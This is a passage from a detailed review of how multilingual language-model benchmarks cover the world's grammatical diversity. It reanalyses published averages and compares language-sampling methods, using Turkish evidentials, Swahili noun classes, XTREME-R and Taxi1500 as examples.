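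XNLI contains only one of those three languages, Chinese. Because the calculation scales small sets up to the size of the reference, each of XNLI's 15 languages counts as about six. Moving a single language to a different bin can therefore change the ranking, and differences of a few hundredths between small datasets should be treated as weak evidence.

Teams auditing a dataset now have better options than word length for well-described languages. URIEL+ includes morphological features, which Khan and colleagues added partly because they were missing, and Grambank covers many of the same features. Word length is still useful for languages without a grammatical description, or as a quick check on a large set.

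That check revealed a gap that the choice of script does not explain. Most of the nine datasets include few or no languages with long average word lengths. Sets with some languages whose words average more than eight characters, such as Universal Dependencies and XCOPA, match the reference better than sets with none, such as XTREME and TyDi QA. XCOPA's long-word language is probably Quechua, a relative of Imbabura Quichua. Many of the world's longest words belong to polysynthetic languages, so a system could do well on most of these benchmarks without processing a verb that expresses a whole sentence.

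Filling the gap will be difficult because even TeDDi has only 12 languages whose words average more than seven characters. Ten of them are extinct, endangered or vulnerable, including Kalaallisut, Chukchi and Plains Cree. The other two are Luvale and Zulu, both Bantu languages.

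## Finding the abilities that go untested

A benchmark can include a language without testing what is distinctive about it. Swahili appears in many benchmarks, but a system can label a Swahili review as positive or negative without getting any noun prefixes right. An audit of feature values therefore shows only what a benchmark could test, and an auditor has to look at the items and the scoring rule to find out what it does test.

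### From a feature value to a test item

The check has three steps.

1. Choose a feature value, such as "has separate words for inclusive and exclusive 'we'".
2. Name the decision this value forces on a system. A system that writes Indonesian has to choose between *kita*, which includes the listener, and *kami*, which does not.
3. Take a correct answer, change only that decision, and score it again. If the score doesn't drop on any item, the benchmark does not test the ability.

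The third step identifies items that contain a feature without testing it. If a reading passage contains *kami* but the question asks for a date, a system that confuses the two words still gets full marks. The table applies the steps to five features.

| Feature value | Decision | Item that fails if the decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evidentials (Turkish) | Which past ending the verb takes | A gap to fill after a text showing that the speaker saw the event |
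| Inclusive and exclusive "we" (Indonesian) | Which word to use for "we" | "We baked this for you", where the listener did none of the baking |
| Noun classes (Swahili) | Which prefix a verb or adjective takes | A sentence whose nearest noun is in a different class from its subject |
| Reduplication (Hindi) | Whether a repeated word is grammar or a slip | A transcript whose meaning changes if the second word disappears |
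| Polysynthetic words (Yupik) | Which pieces go into a word | A long word with one piece changed |

#### Evidentials

The changed answer has to be wrong, and a grammar book can't always reliably show whether it is. The textbook rule for the two Turkish past endings is *-DI* for witnessed events and *-mIş* for the rest. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ...". Both sentences report someone else's words, so the rule calls for *-mIş* in both. But among the answers that used one of the two endings, 68% had *-DI* after a trustworthy source and 52% had it after an untrustworthy one. An answer key based on the rule would have marked most of these answers wrong.

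Ten open models then completed 200 such sentences. Gemma 3 27B shifted in the same direction as the speakers, from 98.5% *-DI* after trustworthy sources to 88.9% after untrustworthy ones, but it used *-DI* far more often than they did. Another model, Orbita, shifted the opposite way. Many answers had neither ending, and even Gemma 3 gave a usable answer only 64.5% of the time. None of the ten is among the strongest current models.

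In every item of this test, the speaker reports something they heard, and only the reliability of the source varies. The test therefore does not show whether a model can distinguish witnessed events from reported ones. Testing this would require pairs of contexts that differ in how the speaker learned of the event, with the model's choices scored against native speakers' answers.

#### Inclusive and exclusive "we"

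No published test seems to focus on this distinction. The closest is *Who is we?* (2022), which looks at whom German *wir* ("we") refers to in parliamentary debates. German uses the same word for both meanings, so the task requires understanding who is meant but not choosing the right word.

The same paper cites a count in which 53.4% of uses of "we" were exclusive and only 14.5% clearly inclusive. A system that always chose the exclusive word would therefore score well on a test built from ordinary sentences. Including equal numbers of exclusive and inclusive uses would prevent this.

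The items also need context, which notes for translators can supply. The paragraphs in MeDLEy, a collection of training texts presented in *Omnilingual MT* (2026), cover 61 grammatical features and come with such notes, for instance on whether an English "we" includes the listener. Translators working from an Indonesian version could delete that note if *kita* or *kami* already made the meaning clear. Similar notes in a test set would let its builder decide which translation is correct.

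#### Noun classes

Swahili sorts its nouns into 18 classes, and verbs and adjectives take a prefix that matches the noun. In *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Kryvosheieva and Levy (2024) tested language models on this with sentence pairs scored like those in MultiBLiMP, the 101-language agreement test. In "The houses of these old scientists are red", the correct word for "red" is *nyekundu*, which agrees with "houses". The wrong version has *wekundu*, which agrees with the nearer noun, "scientists".

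The 18 models averaged 50.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best model reached 60.1%. They averaged 74.1% on verb agreement in Basque and 87.3% on a rule about verb forms in Hindi. In Swahili, they did best when only a short phrase separated the subject and verb, and scores fell sharply as the phrase grew longer.

A program used about 300 words to generate 1,000 pairs for each sentence pattern, and ten native speakers per language checked a sample. They rejected two of the eight Swahili patterns, so this check matters even when the rule looks simple.

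These models are all old, and the oldest, mBERT, dates from 2018. MultiBLiMP cannot show whether newer models do better on noun classes, because its gender items cover only masculine, feminine and neuter.

#### Reduplication

Different systems have to handle reduplication differently. A program that cleans up speech transcripts, for example, has to keep meaningful repetitions and delete accidental ones. *Looks can be Deceptive* (2024) introduced IndicRedRep, a dataset for this task in Hindi, Marathi and Telugu.

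To translate a reduplicated word, a system has to work out what the repetition means. In *BHASA* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled reduplicated Indonesian verbs fairly well, but they were weaker when the repetition meant that an action happened repeatedly or had no natural end point. Neither model translated any of the Tamil items correctly. Both models are several generations old, so the tests are worth rerunning on newer ones.

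When a word is formed by repetition (reduplication), a phone keyboard has to predict the second half. *Writing Across the World's Languages* (2019) reported that keyboards made no allowance for this in Indonesian, and that some people typed the digit 2 to mark the repetition. *From Characters to Words to in Between* (2017) measured how well a model predicts the word straight after a reduplicated one, which is still a useful test for text prediction. A model that read text in word pieces did worst on this measure but not over all words, so the overall average hid the weakness.

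#### Long polysynthetic words

*Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) gives an example from St. Lawrence Island Yupik, *qikmighhaak neghtuk*, "the two small dogs eat". The first word contains "dog", "small" and a marker for two, and the second contains "eat" and an ending for "the two of them". Yupik words can have up to seven word-building pieces between the root and the ending. A good test would change one piece, for instance by removing "small", and check whether the system's translation changes to match.

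No test seems to isolate how well current models handle the long words of polysynthetic languages. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) comes closest. It includes Mandan, a critically endangered polysynthetic language of the United States, and has 500 test sentences per language, taken from grammar books. But a low score on whole sentences does not show whether the long words caused it.

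Automatic scoring can also miss the errors. In *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025), models wrote sentences in Navajo and Arapaho that scored about 0.8 out of 1 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a text with a reference. Speakers of the two languages called the sentences nonsensical and ungrammatical. A scoring rule that rates nonsense this highly could not have detected a wrong piece inside a word. Uppadhyay and colleagues note that in languages whose words have many forms, two common scoring rules, BLEU and exact match, can mark down a valid answer because it looks different from the reference.

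### What translation from English removes

A translated benchmark usually keeps the English answer key, which rules out most tests of distinctions that English does not make.

Suppose a test like XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contains the pair "We are leaving tomorrow" and "You are leaving tomorrow". In English the second sentence may or may not be true, so the label is "neutral". If an Indonesian translator uses *kita*, the "we" that includes the listener, the second sentence does follow and the English label is wrong. If the translator uses *kami*, which excludes the listener, the label stays correct. The English label is therefore sure to carry over only when the answer does not depend on which word the translator chooses.

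In a translation test such as FLORES-200, the system does have to choose, but the scoring can be unfair. Turkish has two correct verb endings for "Ahmet came", and a reference translation can use only one. A system that picks the other loses marks for a valid answer.

Translated tests still cover some features of the target language. Swahili sentences need noun-class prefixes whatever language they were translated from, because the prefixes follow from the nouns. A system that writes Swahili therefore has to get them right. Translation loses the most for features that carry information English speakers can leave out, such as evidentials and the distinction between inclusive and exclusive "we".

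In the 2026 audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, 56% of dataset–language pairs are translated from English, 36% have items written in the language itself, and 8% are partly adapted. Datasets for Europe and East Asia rely most on translation, while those for Sub-Saharan Africa have the highest share of native items. The answer to a native item can at least depend on a distinctive feature of the language, though not every native item tests one.

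### Too few kinds of task

The kind of task also limits which decisions can matter. The audit sorted tasks into 15 categories. The 10 languages in its top resource class have tests in a median of 14 categories, compared with one to three for classes 0 to 2.

Translation accounts for 29% of dataset–language pairs in class 0, and sentiment and other classification tasks account for 25%. Coding, safety and instruction following make up about 1% each. Across all languages, only about 25 pairs test safety, and almost all of them are for languages with more data.

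Sentiment items rarely depend on grammar, since a few words usually reveal whether a review is positive. If a language has only a sentiment test, most of the decisions in the table above go untested, even if native speakers wrote every item. Translating into the language requires far more grammar, but whether a mistake lowers the score depends on the scoring rule and the reference translation.

### How far MultiBLiMP reaches

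MultiBLiMP tests grammar directly in more languages than any other benchmark of its kind, but its coverage varies by feature. It has at least ten test pairs for subject–verb agreement in 90 languages for number (such as singular or plural), 87 for person and only 34 for gender. Its tests of number agreement include the dual, a form for exactly two, in just eight languages.

Some of the scores are so high that they barely distinguish models. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls the test "fairly simple" because even small models with 125 million parameters average 95.8% on European languages. It also found no comparable test for Indonesian, although the language has plenty of online text.

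A model that does well on agreement may do worse on other grammar. *BLiMPPI* (2026) uses similar sentence pairs to test polarity items, words like English "ever" that need a negative or similar context. Six models averaged 66.7% on its Icelandic pairs, against 86.4% on MultiBLiMP, and 87.5% on its Greek pairs, against 98.6%. The Icelandic gap is less certain because it rests on 47 pairs and one model scored only 6.4%. Without that model, the Icelandic averages are 78.7% and 90.1%, which narrows the gap from 19.7 points to 11.4.

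#### Four ways of asking

In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) reran MultiBLiMP with four evaluation methods on six families of open models. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The table shows results for the largest model in each family, averaged over all 101 languages.

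| Method | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| The same, after a line in English naming the language | 83.6% | 80.1% |
| The same, after a line in the language itself | 84.0% | 80.6% |
| Ask the model which sentence is correct | 70.1% | 69.6% |

The evaluation method changes the score by up to 14 points on average, and by much more for some models. Before post-training, Llama 3 8B scored 80.9% when Chen and Jumelet compared probabilities but 54.5% when they asked it directly, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A low score on direct questions can therefore mean that a model is poor at answering in the required format. After post-training, Gemma 4 31B scored higher when asked directly (82.3%) than when probabilities were compared (76.1%). Chen and Jumelet recommend reporting results from several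 methods.

Post-training hurt performance more on rarer grammatical forms. Gemma 4 31B's loss rate, which counts items the model got right before post-training and wrong afterwards, was 37.4% on dual forms and 11.7% on third-person forms. Someone who tests only the model before post-training could miss errors that users of the assistant will see.

Before post-training, average accuracy was 97.9% in the seven languages with the most web text and 65.3% in the 36 with the least. The second group includes extinct languages such as Gothic, so its average is not a good estimate for living languages with little data. This group also has fewer test pairs per language. Chen and Jumelet switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and leaving it on might have improved the models' answers to direct questions.

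### Knowing about a language and being able to use it

MultiBLiMP tests whether a model prefers correct sentences, which is part of using a language. Other benchmarks test whether a model knows facts about a language or can apply a rule explained to it. Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee having the others. For example, a native speaker may use evidentials correctly without ever having heard of them, and a linguist can describe a language without speaking it.

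#### Questions made from WALS

*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) turns the 192 WALS features into multiple-choice questions. One question is how large a language's consonant inventory is, with five options from "small" to "large". The answers come from 76,475 entries for 2,660 languages, making this by far the widest test in this section.

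GPT-4o averaged 36.7%, Llama 3.3 70B 26.5% and Gemma 3 27B 24.6%. Random guessing would give 23.4%, and always choosing the most common value would give 53.9%. The second baseline has an advantage because it uses the distribution of the correct answers, but the comparison still shows that these models, all now old, had learned little about individual languages.

In a sample of 100 more fully described languages, GPT-4o did best on Hebrew (70.2%) and English (69.8%) and worst on Maricopa (25.4%), a language of Arizona. GPT-4o writes fluent English, so its score on English is a poor measure of how well it uses the language. Some of its mistakes may be disagreements over definitions, like those between WALS and Grambank.

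A developer should therefore not use this benchmark to decide whether a system works in a language. It is more relevant to people who want a model to fill gaps in a typological database.

#### Applying a rule from a grammar book

*LINGGYM* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives a model some of the information a linguist would have and asks it to choose a missing word from four options, so guessing would score 25%. Its 19,612 example sentences come from grammars of 18 little-studied languages, mostly from Africa and the Pacific. The best model, DeepSeek-R1 32B, improved as it received more of this information.

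| Information given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The sentence with a gap | 39.6% |
| Plus a label for each word's meaning and grammar | 48.2% |
| Plus the grammar book's explanation | 65.5% |
| Plus an English translation | 81.2% |

The 17-point gain from the explanation is the best evidence that the model can apply a described rule. The last gain is harder to interpret because the English translation often reveals the meaning of the missing word. Even the first score is above chance, perhaps because the public grammars were in the training data or because the sentence itself contains clues.

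Errors remained with all four kinds of help. In Ulwa, a language of Papua New Guinea, the model chose *maweka* for "also", where the correct form is *moweka*. LingGym is also uneven. It has 3,766 examples for Papuan Malay but only 21 for Ik, and 85% of its items concern syntax. LingGym did not test the largest models of the time because of the cost.

*LingBench++* (Lian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collects 96 problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples, without an explanation. One problem lists nine forms of the Ubykh verb "give", each a single word that means a whole sentence, such as "we give you to him". This is close to the missing test for polysynthetic words, but it tests reasoning about a few examples rather than command of the language.

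#### Invented languages

In *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, Taguchi and Sproat (2025) tested whether models could apply grammar rules in languages that no model could have learned from text. They invented nine grammars. Eight borrow features from real languages, including Turkish, Welsh and Fijian, and the ninth combines rare features. Models had to rearrange 45 English sentences to fit each grammar and add labels for its endings and prefixes. If the verb comes first, for example, "the cat caught the fish" becomes "caught the cat the fish".

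Models made more word-order errors when the grammar had an unusual order, such as verb–object–subject, than when it had one of the three common orders. The instructions state the order explicitly, so a rare order is in principle no harder to follow. But the correlation was weak, at 0.29, so the difference between common and rare orders accounts for only about 8% of the variation in errors. With only nine grammars, other differences between them could also explain part of the correlation.

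The models differed more from one another. On a combined measure of word-order and labelling errors, where lower is better, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 14.7, GPT-5 34.8 and GPT-4o mini 68.1 when they also saw four worked examples. The ninth grammar was the hardest, with an average of 85.2 across models, compared with 28.3 for the one based on Welsh.

The grammars have a setting for inclusive and exclusive "we", but the error rates combine it with all other settings, so they do not show how well models handle it. The grammars have no Bantu-style noun classes. Every sentence also starts in English, and traces of English often remain in the output, such as the "do" of "do not". The test therefore measures how well a model changes English according to instructions, which is easier than composing a sentence in a language with a different grammar.

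## Reading an average score from a skewed set

Benchmark reports usually summarize a multilingual model's performance as its average score over all the languages tested. If the set is skewed, that average mainly reflects how well the model does on the type of language most common in the set.

Suppose a benchmark has four suffixing languages and one prefixing language. System A scores 80 on each suffixing language and 40 on the prefixing one, while system B scores 70 on all five. The language average, the mean over all languages, is 72 for A and 70 for B. The group average is the mean of the group means, where each group contains the languages that share a feature value. It is 60 for A and 70 for B, so the ranking reverses.

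The language average is right for someone who cares about exactly these five languages, and the group average is right for someone who wants both types to count equally. *Average Is Not Enough* (Pikuliak and Šimko, 2023) argues that simple averages favour dominant language families, and that researchers should also use comparative linguistics to examine multilingual results.

### XTREME-R grouped by prefixes and suffixes

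In their 2024 review, Ploeger and colleagues calculated both averages for XTREME-R, grouping languages by Dryer's WALS feature on prefixes and suffixes (26A). Most of the languages in each of its ten tests are predominantly suffixing, from 6 of 11 in XCOPA to 10 of 11 in Mewsli-X, which tests linking names in news articles to the right Wikipedia entry. None of the tests has a predominantly prefixing language.

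The effect is largest on Tatoeba, a test in which a model must find a sentence's translation. The table shows results for XLM-R, a multilingual model from 2020. The last column comes from the counts on Dryer's map.

| Group | Languages in Tatoeba | Mean score | Share of languages in WALS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no affixation | 3 | 77.43 | 15% |
| Predominantly suffixing | 28 | 82.10 | 42% |
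| Moderate preference for suffixing | 3 | 76.37 | 13% |
| Equal prefixing and suffixing | 1 (Basque) | 58.60 | 15% |
| Moderate preference for prefixing | 1 (Swahili) | 31.30 | 10% |
| Predominantly prefixing | 0 | – | 6% |
| No value in WALS | 5 | 63.74 | – |

The language average is 77.29, and the published group average is more than 12 points lower, at 64.92. Swahili's score has a weight of 1/41 in the language average and 1/6 in the group average. Ploeger and colleagues report 25 such comparisons for three models across the ten tests, and the group average is lower in 21 of them.

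### Recomputing the published figures

The group average of 64.92 for Tatoeba is the mean of all six group scores above, including the 63.74 for languages with no value in WALS, although these languages are left out according to the table's caption. The five languages are grouped only because WALS has no value for them, so they should not count as a type. Without them, the group average is 65.16.

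That correction is small, but it matters more in XCOPA, for which *XTREME-R* lists XLM-R's score in each language. The predominantly suffixing languages (Estonian, Indonesian, Italian, Tamil, Turkish and Chinese) average 73.93. Thai and Vietnamese, which have little affixation, average 75.30. Swahili scores 61.8. XLM-R scores lowest on the two languages with no value for affixation, Haitian Creole (52.6) and Quechua (52.8).

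- The published group average is (73.93 + 75.30 + 61.80 + 52.70) / 4 = 65.93, which is 3.28 below the language average of 69.22.
- Without the fourth group it is (73.93 + 75.30 + 61.80) / 3 = 70.34, which is 1.12 above the language average.

The second comparison is still unfair because the language average of 69.22 includes Haitian Creole and Quechua, which the group average of 70.34 leaves out. Over the nine languages with a value, the language average is 72.89, which is 2.55 higher than the group average. The next table applies the same correction to all five tests that include languages without a value. All the scores are XLM-R's.

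| Test | Languages with a value | Published group average | Published gap | Corrected group average | Language average, same languages | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tatoeba | 36 of 41 | 64.92 | −12.36 | 65.16 | 79.17 | −14.01 |
| Parts of speech | 36 of 38 | 71.12 | −3.84 | 67.77 | 74.43 | −6.66 |
| XCOPA | 9 of 11 | 65.93 | −3.28 | 70.34 | 72.89 | −2.55 |
| Names in Wikipedia text | 40 of 48 | 62.02 | −2.41 | 61.69 | 64.58 | −2.89 |
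| TyDi QA | 8 of 9 | 62.57 | −1.72 | 63.72 | 64.94 | −1.22 |

The direction of the published result survives in all five tests, but the size changes, and for parts of speech the gap nearly doubles.

Ploeger and colleagues also grouped the languages by the order of subject, verb and object. For one dataset, XCOPA, the correction removes the gap entirely. They report a group average 3.06 below the language average, but the seven subject–verb–object languages average 72.89 and the two subject–object–verb languages average 72.90. The published gap therefore came from Haitian Creole and Quechua, which have no value for word order either.

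### Groups of one language

A more serious problem remains after the correction, because several groups contain a single language. In Mewsli-X, ten languages are predominantly suffixing and average 47.86. The eleventh, Persian, has a moderate preference for suffixing and scores 24.60. The average over languages is 45.75, but the average over groups is 36.23 because Persian gets half the weight, ten times as much as any other language. Persian's score is also the least reliable, since it is based on only 428 of the 15,000 test items, while each of the other languages has more than 1,400.

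When a group contains only one language, we also can't tell whether its score reflects the feature or something else about the language. Swahili is the only language in the group with a moderate preference for prefixing, and that group scores 27 points below the next worst on Tatoeba. But on TyDi QA, mT5 scores higher on Swahili (87.2) than on any other language. Neither result is enough to conclude that prefixes are hard or easy for models.

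The instability can be estimated. Suppose that scores vary by about the same amount within every group and that languages are independent of one another. A group average over *G* groups, where group *g* has *n*_g languages, is then as noisy as a plain average over this many languages:

*n*_eff = *G*² / Σ_g (1/*n*_g)

Tatoeba's 36 languages fall into five groups of 1, 1, 28, 3 and 3. The reciprocals of these sizes sum to 2.70, and 5² / 2.70 is about 9, so the group average is only as stable as a plain average over 9 languages. For Mewsli-X, which has 11 languages, the equivalent number is below 4. Nearly three quarters of the noise in Tatoeba's group average comes from Basque and Swahili, each the only language in its group, and almost none comes from the 28 suffixing languages. Removing Swahili raises the group average from 65.16 to 73.63, but raises the language average only from 79.17 to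 80.54.

Individual languages can also decide which model looks better. On the test of names in Wikipedia text, XLM-R has a language average of 64.58 and mBERT 62.99, over the 40 languages with a value. The corrected group average reverses the order, with 61.85 for mBERT and 61.69 for XLM-R, because mBERT does better on Swahili and Basque. Without those two languages, XLM-R leads again, 58.82 to 57.18.

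### Which feature, and which weights

The result also depends on the feature used to group the languages. For parts of speech, with the same model and the same 36 languages, the corrected group average is 6.66 below the language average when the groups are based on affixes and 1.27 above it when they are based on word order.

One reason is the group that WALS labels "no dominant order", which in XTREME-R consists of German, Dutch, Greek and Hungarian. XLM-R averages 86.97 on these four languages, which make up 11% of the languages but get 25% of the weight. So a method meant to reduce the influence of well-studied European languages can increase it.

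An estimate of the score on a typical language should weight each group by its share of the world's languages, not equally. With the shares in WALS as weights, XLM-R's average on Tatoeba is 71.6, about halfway between the average over languages (79.2) and the equally weighted average over groups (65.2). This leaves out the 6% of languages that are predominantly prefixing, for which there is no score. If their mean could be anything from 0 to 100, the average with them included could be anything from 67.3 to 73.3.

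That range covers only the missing group. The weighted average also relies heavily on single languages. In that average, Basque alone represents 15% of the world's languages, and its score cannot show how well a model would do on all of them.

### What to report instead

Scores for each language are the most useful results to publish. All the corrections above were possible only because *XTREME-R* published them. Ploeger and colleagues also prefer separate scores, but note that papers often lack the space, in which case the full list can go in an appendix.

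A summary can then give the language average, the mean of each group with the number of languages in it, and the names of any languages that are alone in their group. It should also list the feature values that no language in the test has. For XLM-R on Tatoeba, such a summary might read as follows:

The model averages 79.2 on the 36 languages that WALS classifies by their use of prefixes and suffixes. It averages 82.1 on the 28 predominantly suffixing languages and about 77 on the six with few affixes or a moderate preference for suffixes. It scores 58.6 on Basque and 31.3 on Swahili, the other two. The test has no predominantly prefixing languages.

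A reader learns more from these four sentences than from either average. If a paper reports a group average, it should compare it with the language average over the same languages and state how much the group average changes when the most influential language is left out.

A comparison of two models should also include the number of languages on which each one scores higher. On the names test, XLM-R scores higher in 29 of the 48 languages, mBERT in 17, and they tie in two. XLM-R trails mBERT by the most on Chinese, where it scores 25.8 and mBERT scores 43.3. An engineer who used the language average to choose a model for Chinese would pick the worse one.

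An average can also be far from the scores of almost all the languages behind it. *XTREME-R* includes simple reading questions in 50 languages, such as "Heinrich is darker than Harald. Who is less dark?" It reports an average error rate of 47.3% for XLM-R on these comparisons, but 25 languages have rates below 25%, 19 have rates above 88%, and only six fall in between. Some of the extreme rates may come from the test itself. The questions were made by filling names into translated templates, and *XTREME-R* warns that in languages such as Turkish and Finnish the ending attached to a name changes with its spelling.

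### What a sample of 20 languages shows

Regrouping can only reweight the languages a benchmark already has. To find out how far the average score from a typical choice of languages is from the true average, one needs scores for a very large number of languages, from which to draw smaller samples. Ploeger and colleagues did this for three tasks in 2026.

Each sample had 20 languages. One contained the languages most often used in papers that claim typological diversity. Others were drawn at random, either from all the languages or evenly across families or genera. Two more came from algorithms that use grammatical distances from Grambank. MaxSum tends to pick the most extreme languages, and MaxMin picks languages so that even the closest two are far apart.

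#### Topic classification in 1,506 languages

The data for the first task come from *Taxi1500*, by Ma, Imani and colleagues (2023), who paid people to sort 1,077 English verses of the New Testament into six topics, such as faith, sin and violence. The Bible has the same verse numbers in every translation, so they could copy the labels to about 1,500 languages without hiring speakers of each one. In the zero-shot version, a model learns the task from English verses and then classifies verses in another language.

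The table shows the average score for each way of choosing the 20 languages. The figures after ± are standard deviations over ten draws.

| Model | All languages | Commonly used | Random | By family | By genus | MaxSum | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 13.7 | 39.7 | 14.3 ± 1.7 | 12.7 ± 1.2 | 13.5 ± 1.3 | 12.7 | 13.7 |
| XLM-R-base | 11.0 | 56.8 | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 9.7 ± 1.9 | 11.0 ± 2.8 | 7.7 | 13.8 |
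| XLM-R-large | 10.1 | 59.7 | 12.4 ± 3.3 | 8.6 ± 2.1 | 10.3 ± 3.1 | 5.9 | 13.6 |
| Glot500-m | 14.4 | 54.6 | 16.8 ± 3.6 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.9 ± 3.0 | 9.6 | 13.9 |

Scores on the commonly used languages overstate performance. XLM-R-large scores 59.7 on them but only 10.1 when all languages are included. They also rank the models wrongly, since XLM-R-large is the best of the four on the commonly used languages and the worst when all languages are included.

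Ploeger and colleagues label these low scores as accuracy, but the scores fit much better with macro-F1, the measure Ma and colleagues use, which gives each of the six topics equal weight. A model that answered "recommendation", the most common topic, for every verse would have an accuracy of 26% but a macro-F1 of about 7. XLM-R-large's average of 10.1 therefore means that it can hardly do the task in most languages, and a difference of two or three points between samples at this level is weak evidence about the model.

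Training data partly explains the low average. By Ma and colleagues' count, 1,149 of the languages are in none of the four models' training data, and only 73 are in all four. These counts don't show how much of the gap is due to training data and how much to grammar. But Ploeger and colleagues also drew samples only from the languages each model was trained on, and the commonly used languages still overstated performance.

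Ma and colleagues report results for ten languages that are in the training data of all four models. Among these, XLM-R-base scores 66 on Persian and 63 on Korean, but 15 on Hebrew and 7 on Malayalam. An average over "supported" languages can therefore hide very low scores, and it depends heavily on which of those languages a benchmark includes.

The size of the overstatement also depends on the setup. In the zero-shot test, XLM-R-base averages 45 on the same ten languages and 14 on ten languages that are in no model's training data. Training it on 860 labelled verses in the language being tested raises these averages to 54 and 45, which shrinks the gap from 31 points to 9. A 50-point overstatement is therefore specific to zero-shot testing.

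#### Translation into English

For the second task, Ploeger and colleagues used published results for NLLB-200, Meta's 2022 translation model, on 89 languages from FLORES-200. They chose only languages written in the Latin alphabet so that differences between scripts wouldn't affect the comparison. The scores are BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation.

| Sample | Average BLEU |
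|---|---|
| All 89 languages | 32.69 |
| Commonly used | 46.64 |
| Random | 34.74 ± 3.29 |
| By family | 32.74 ± 1.18 |
| By genus | 33.00 ± 0.98 |
| MaxSum | 30.05 |
| MaxMin | 31.52 |

The overstatement is smaller here, at 14 points or 43%, but in some ways more informative, because NLLB-200 was built for the languages in FLORES-200, so none of these scores are for languages new to the model. Ploeger and colleagues acknowledge that similarity to English may affect the results, and that leaving out other scripts limits how far they generalise.

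#### Tokens per Bible verse

The third task concerns tokenisers. When a tokeniser splits a language's text into more pieces, or tokens, the text costs more to process, because providers charge by the token, and answers take longer. Ploeger and colleagues took 1,000 Bible verses in each of 571 languages, again only in the Latin alphabet, and counted the tokens per verse produced by the tokenisers of mBERT, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and Phi 4.

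With all four tokenisers, the 20 commonly used languages need considerably fewer tokens than the full set, and their token counts generally vary less. The MaxMin sample is closer to the full set in both average and spread. This is the only one of the three experiments with models from late 2024, and it shows that the problem did not end with mBERT and XLM-R. But Ploeger and colleagues did not sample by family or genus for this task, so the experiment cannot show whether those simpler methods would have done as well.

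### Are typological samples better than samples by family?

Ploeger and colleagues conclude that their algorithms give more realistic estimates than the commonly used languages do, and their tables clearly support this. The evidence that the algorithms also beat sampling by family or genus is much weaker. In topic classification, the average of the draws by genus is within 0.2 points of the full average for three of the four models and 1.5 points away for Glot500-m. MaxMin matches the full average for mBERT and is 0.5 points away for Glot500-m, but it is off by 2.8 for XLM-R-base and 3.5 for XLM-R-large. In translation, the draws by family are off by 0.05 points and those by genus by 0.31, compared with 1.17 for MaxMin.

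The MaxSum average is further from the full average than the MaxMin average in all five comparisons, and always below it. Ploeger and colleagues present this as an advantage for anyone who wants a worst-case estimate, since the algorithm is designed to pick extreme languages. A MaxSum average should therefore be labelled as a worst-case estimate.

A good argument for the algorithms is that they return the same sample every time. The figures for random draws are averages over ten draws, which together can include up to 200 languages. A team limited to 20 languages gets a single draw, which may be lucky or unlucky. Ploeger and colleagues object to sampling by family because it leaves the choice of a language within each family to chance.

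We can use the standard deviations to check how much this matters. The table gives the typical error of one draw by genus, which combines the spread of those draws with the distance between their average and the full average.

| Test and model | Typical error of one draw by genus | Error of MaxMin |
|---|---|---|
| Topics, mBERT | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Topics, XLM-R-base | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Topics, XLM-R-large | 3.1 | 3.5 |
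| Topics, Glot500-m | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Translation, NLLB-200 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

MaxMin is clearly better in two comparisons and about level in the other three. This gives the reply some support, but the four topic rows all use the same MaxMin sample, so they are not independent. A fixed sample also gives every team the same error. If MaxMin happens to choose languages on which XLM-R does unusually well, every team that uses it will overestimate XLM-R, whereas the errors of random draws differ between teams and partly cancel out.

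Any of these methods removes most of the error from the commonly used languages, which is 26 to 50 points in topic classification. The choice of method changes the estimate by a few points at most.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the 20-language experiments on classification or translation with models from 2025 or 2026, so the sixfold gap isn't established for current systems. The closest recent evidence is Chen and Jumelet's 2026 test of grammatical agreement. A benchmark limited to the seven languages with the most web text would make the open models they tested look almost perfect and hide much lower scores in the languages with the least web text.

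*Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that results from one dataset can underestimate as well as overestimate performance in languages with little data. It adds that the choice of languages, the training and the evaluation setup all affect published scores at once, and it proposes a way to separate their effects. Uppadhyay and colleagues also warn that current practice can overstate progress, but they infer this from the coverage of the 51 benchmarks they audited. Measuring the size of the overstatement would require new scores in many more languages.

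## Separating the effect of grammar from the effect of training data

Little-studied languages may get low scores because models see little text in them during training, rather than because of their grammar. If the lack of text fully explained the low scores, a benchmark builder could choose languages by resource class and ignore typology. The remedy also depends on the cause, since more text fixes a shortage of data, while a problem with grammar might need a different tokeniser or model.

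The data explanation has strong support. When Chen and Jumelet tested grammatical agreement, average accuracy before post-training rose with the amount of web text, from 65% in the lowest of four language tiers to 83%, 94% and 98% in the others. TinyAya, a small model built for wide language coverage, showed a similar rise, from 62% to 98%. But accuracy also varied widely among languages in the lowest tier, with a standard deviation of about 20 points, compared with about 1 point in the top tier. Small test sets account for some of that spread, and grammar could account for some of the rest.

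### Amharic and Arabic

Joshi and colleagues blame grammar for the poor result for Amharic in finding translations of English sentences. Amharic has nine "ignored" grammatical feature values, which no well-resourced language has, and an error rate of 60.71%. Arabic, a related language, has no ignored values and an error rate of 7.8%.

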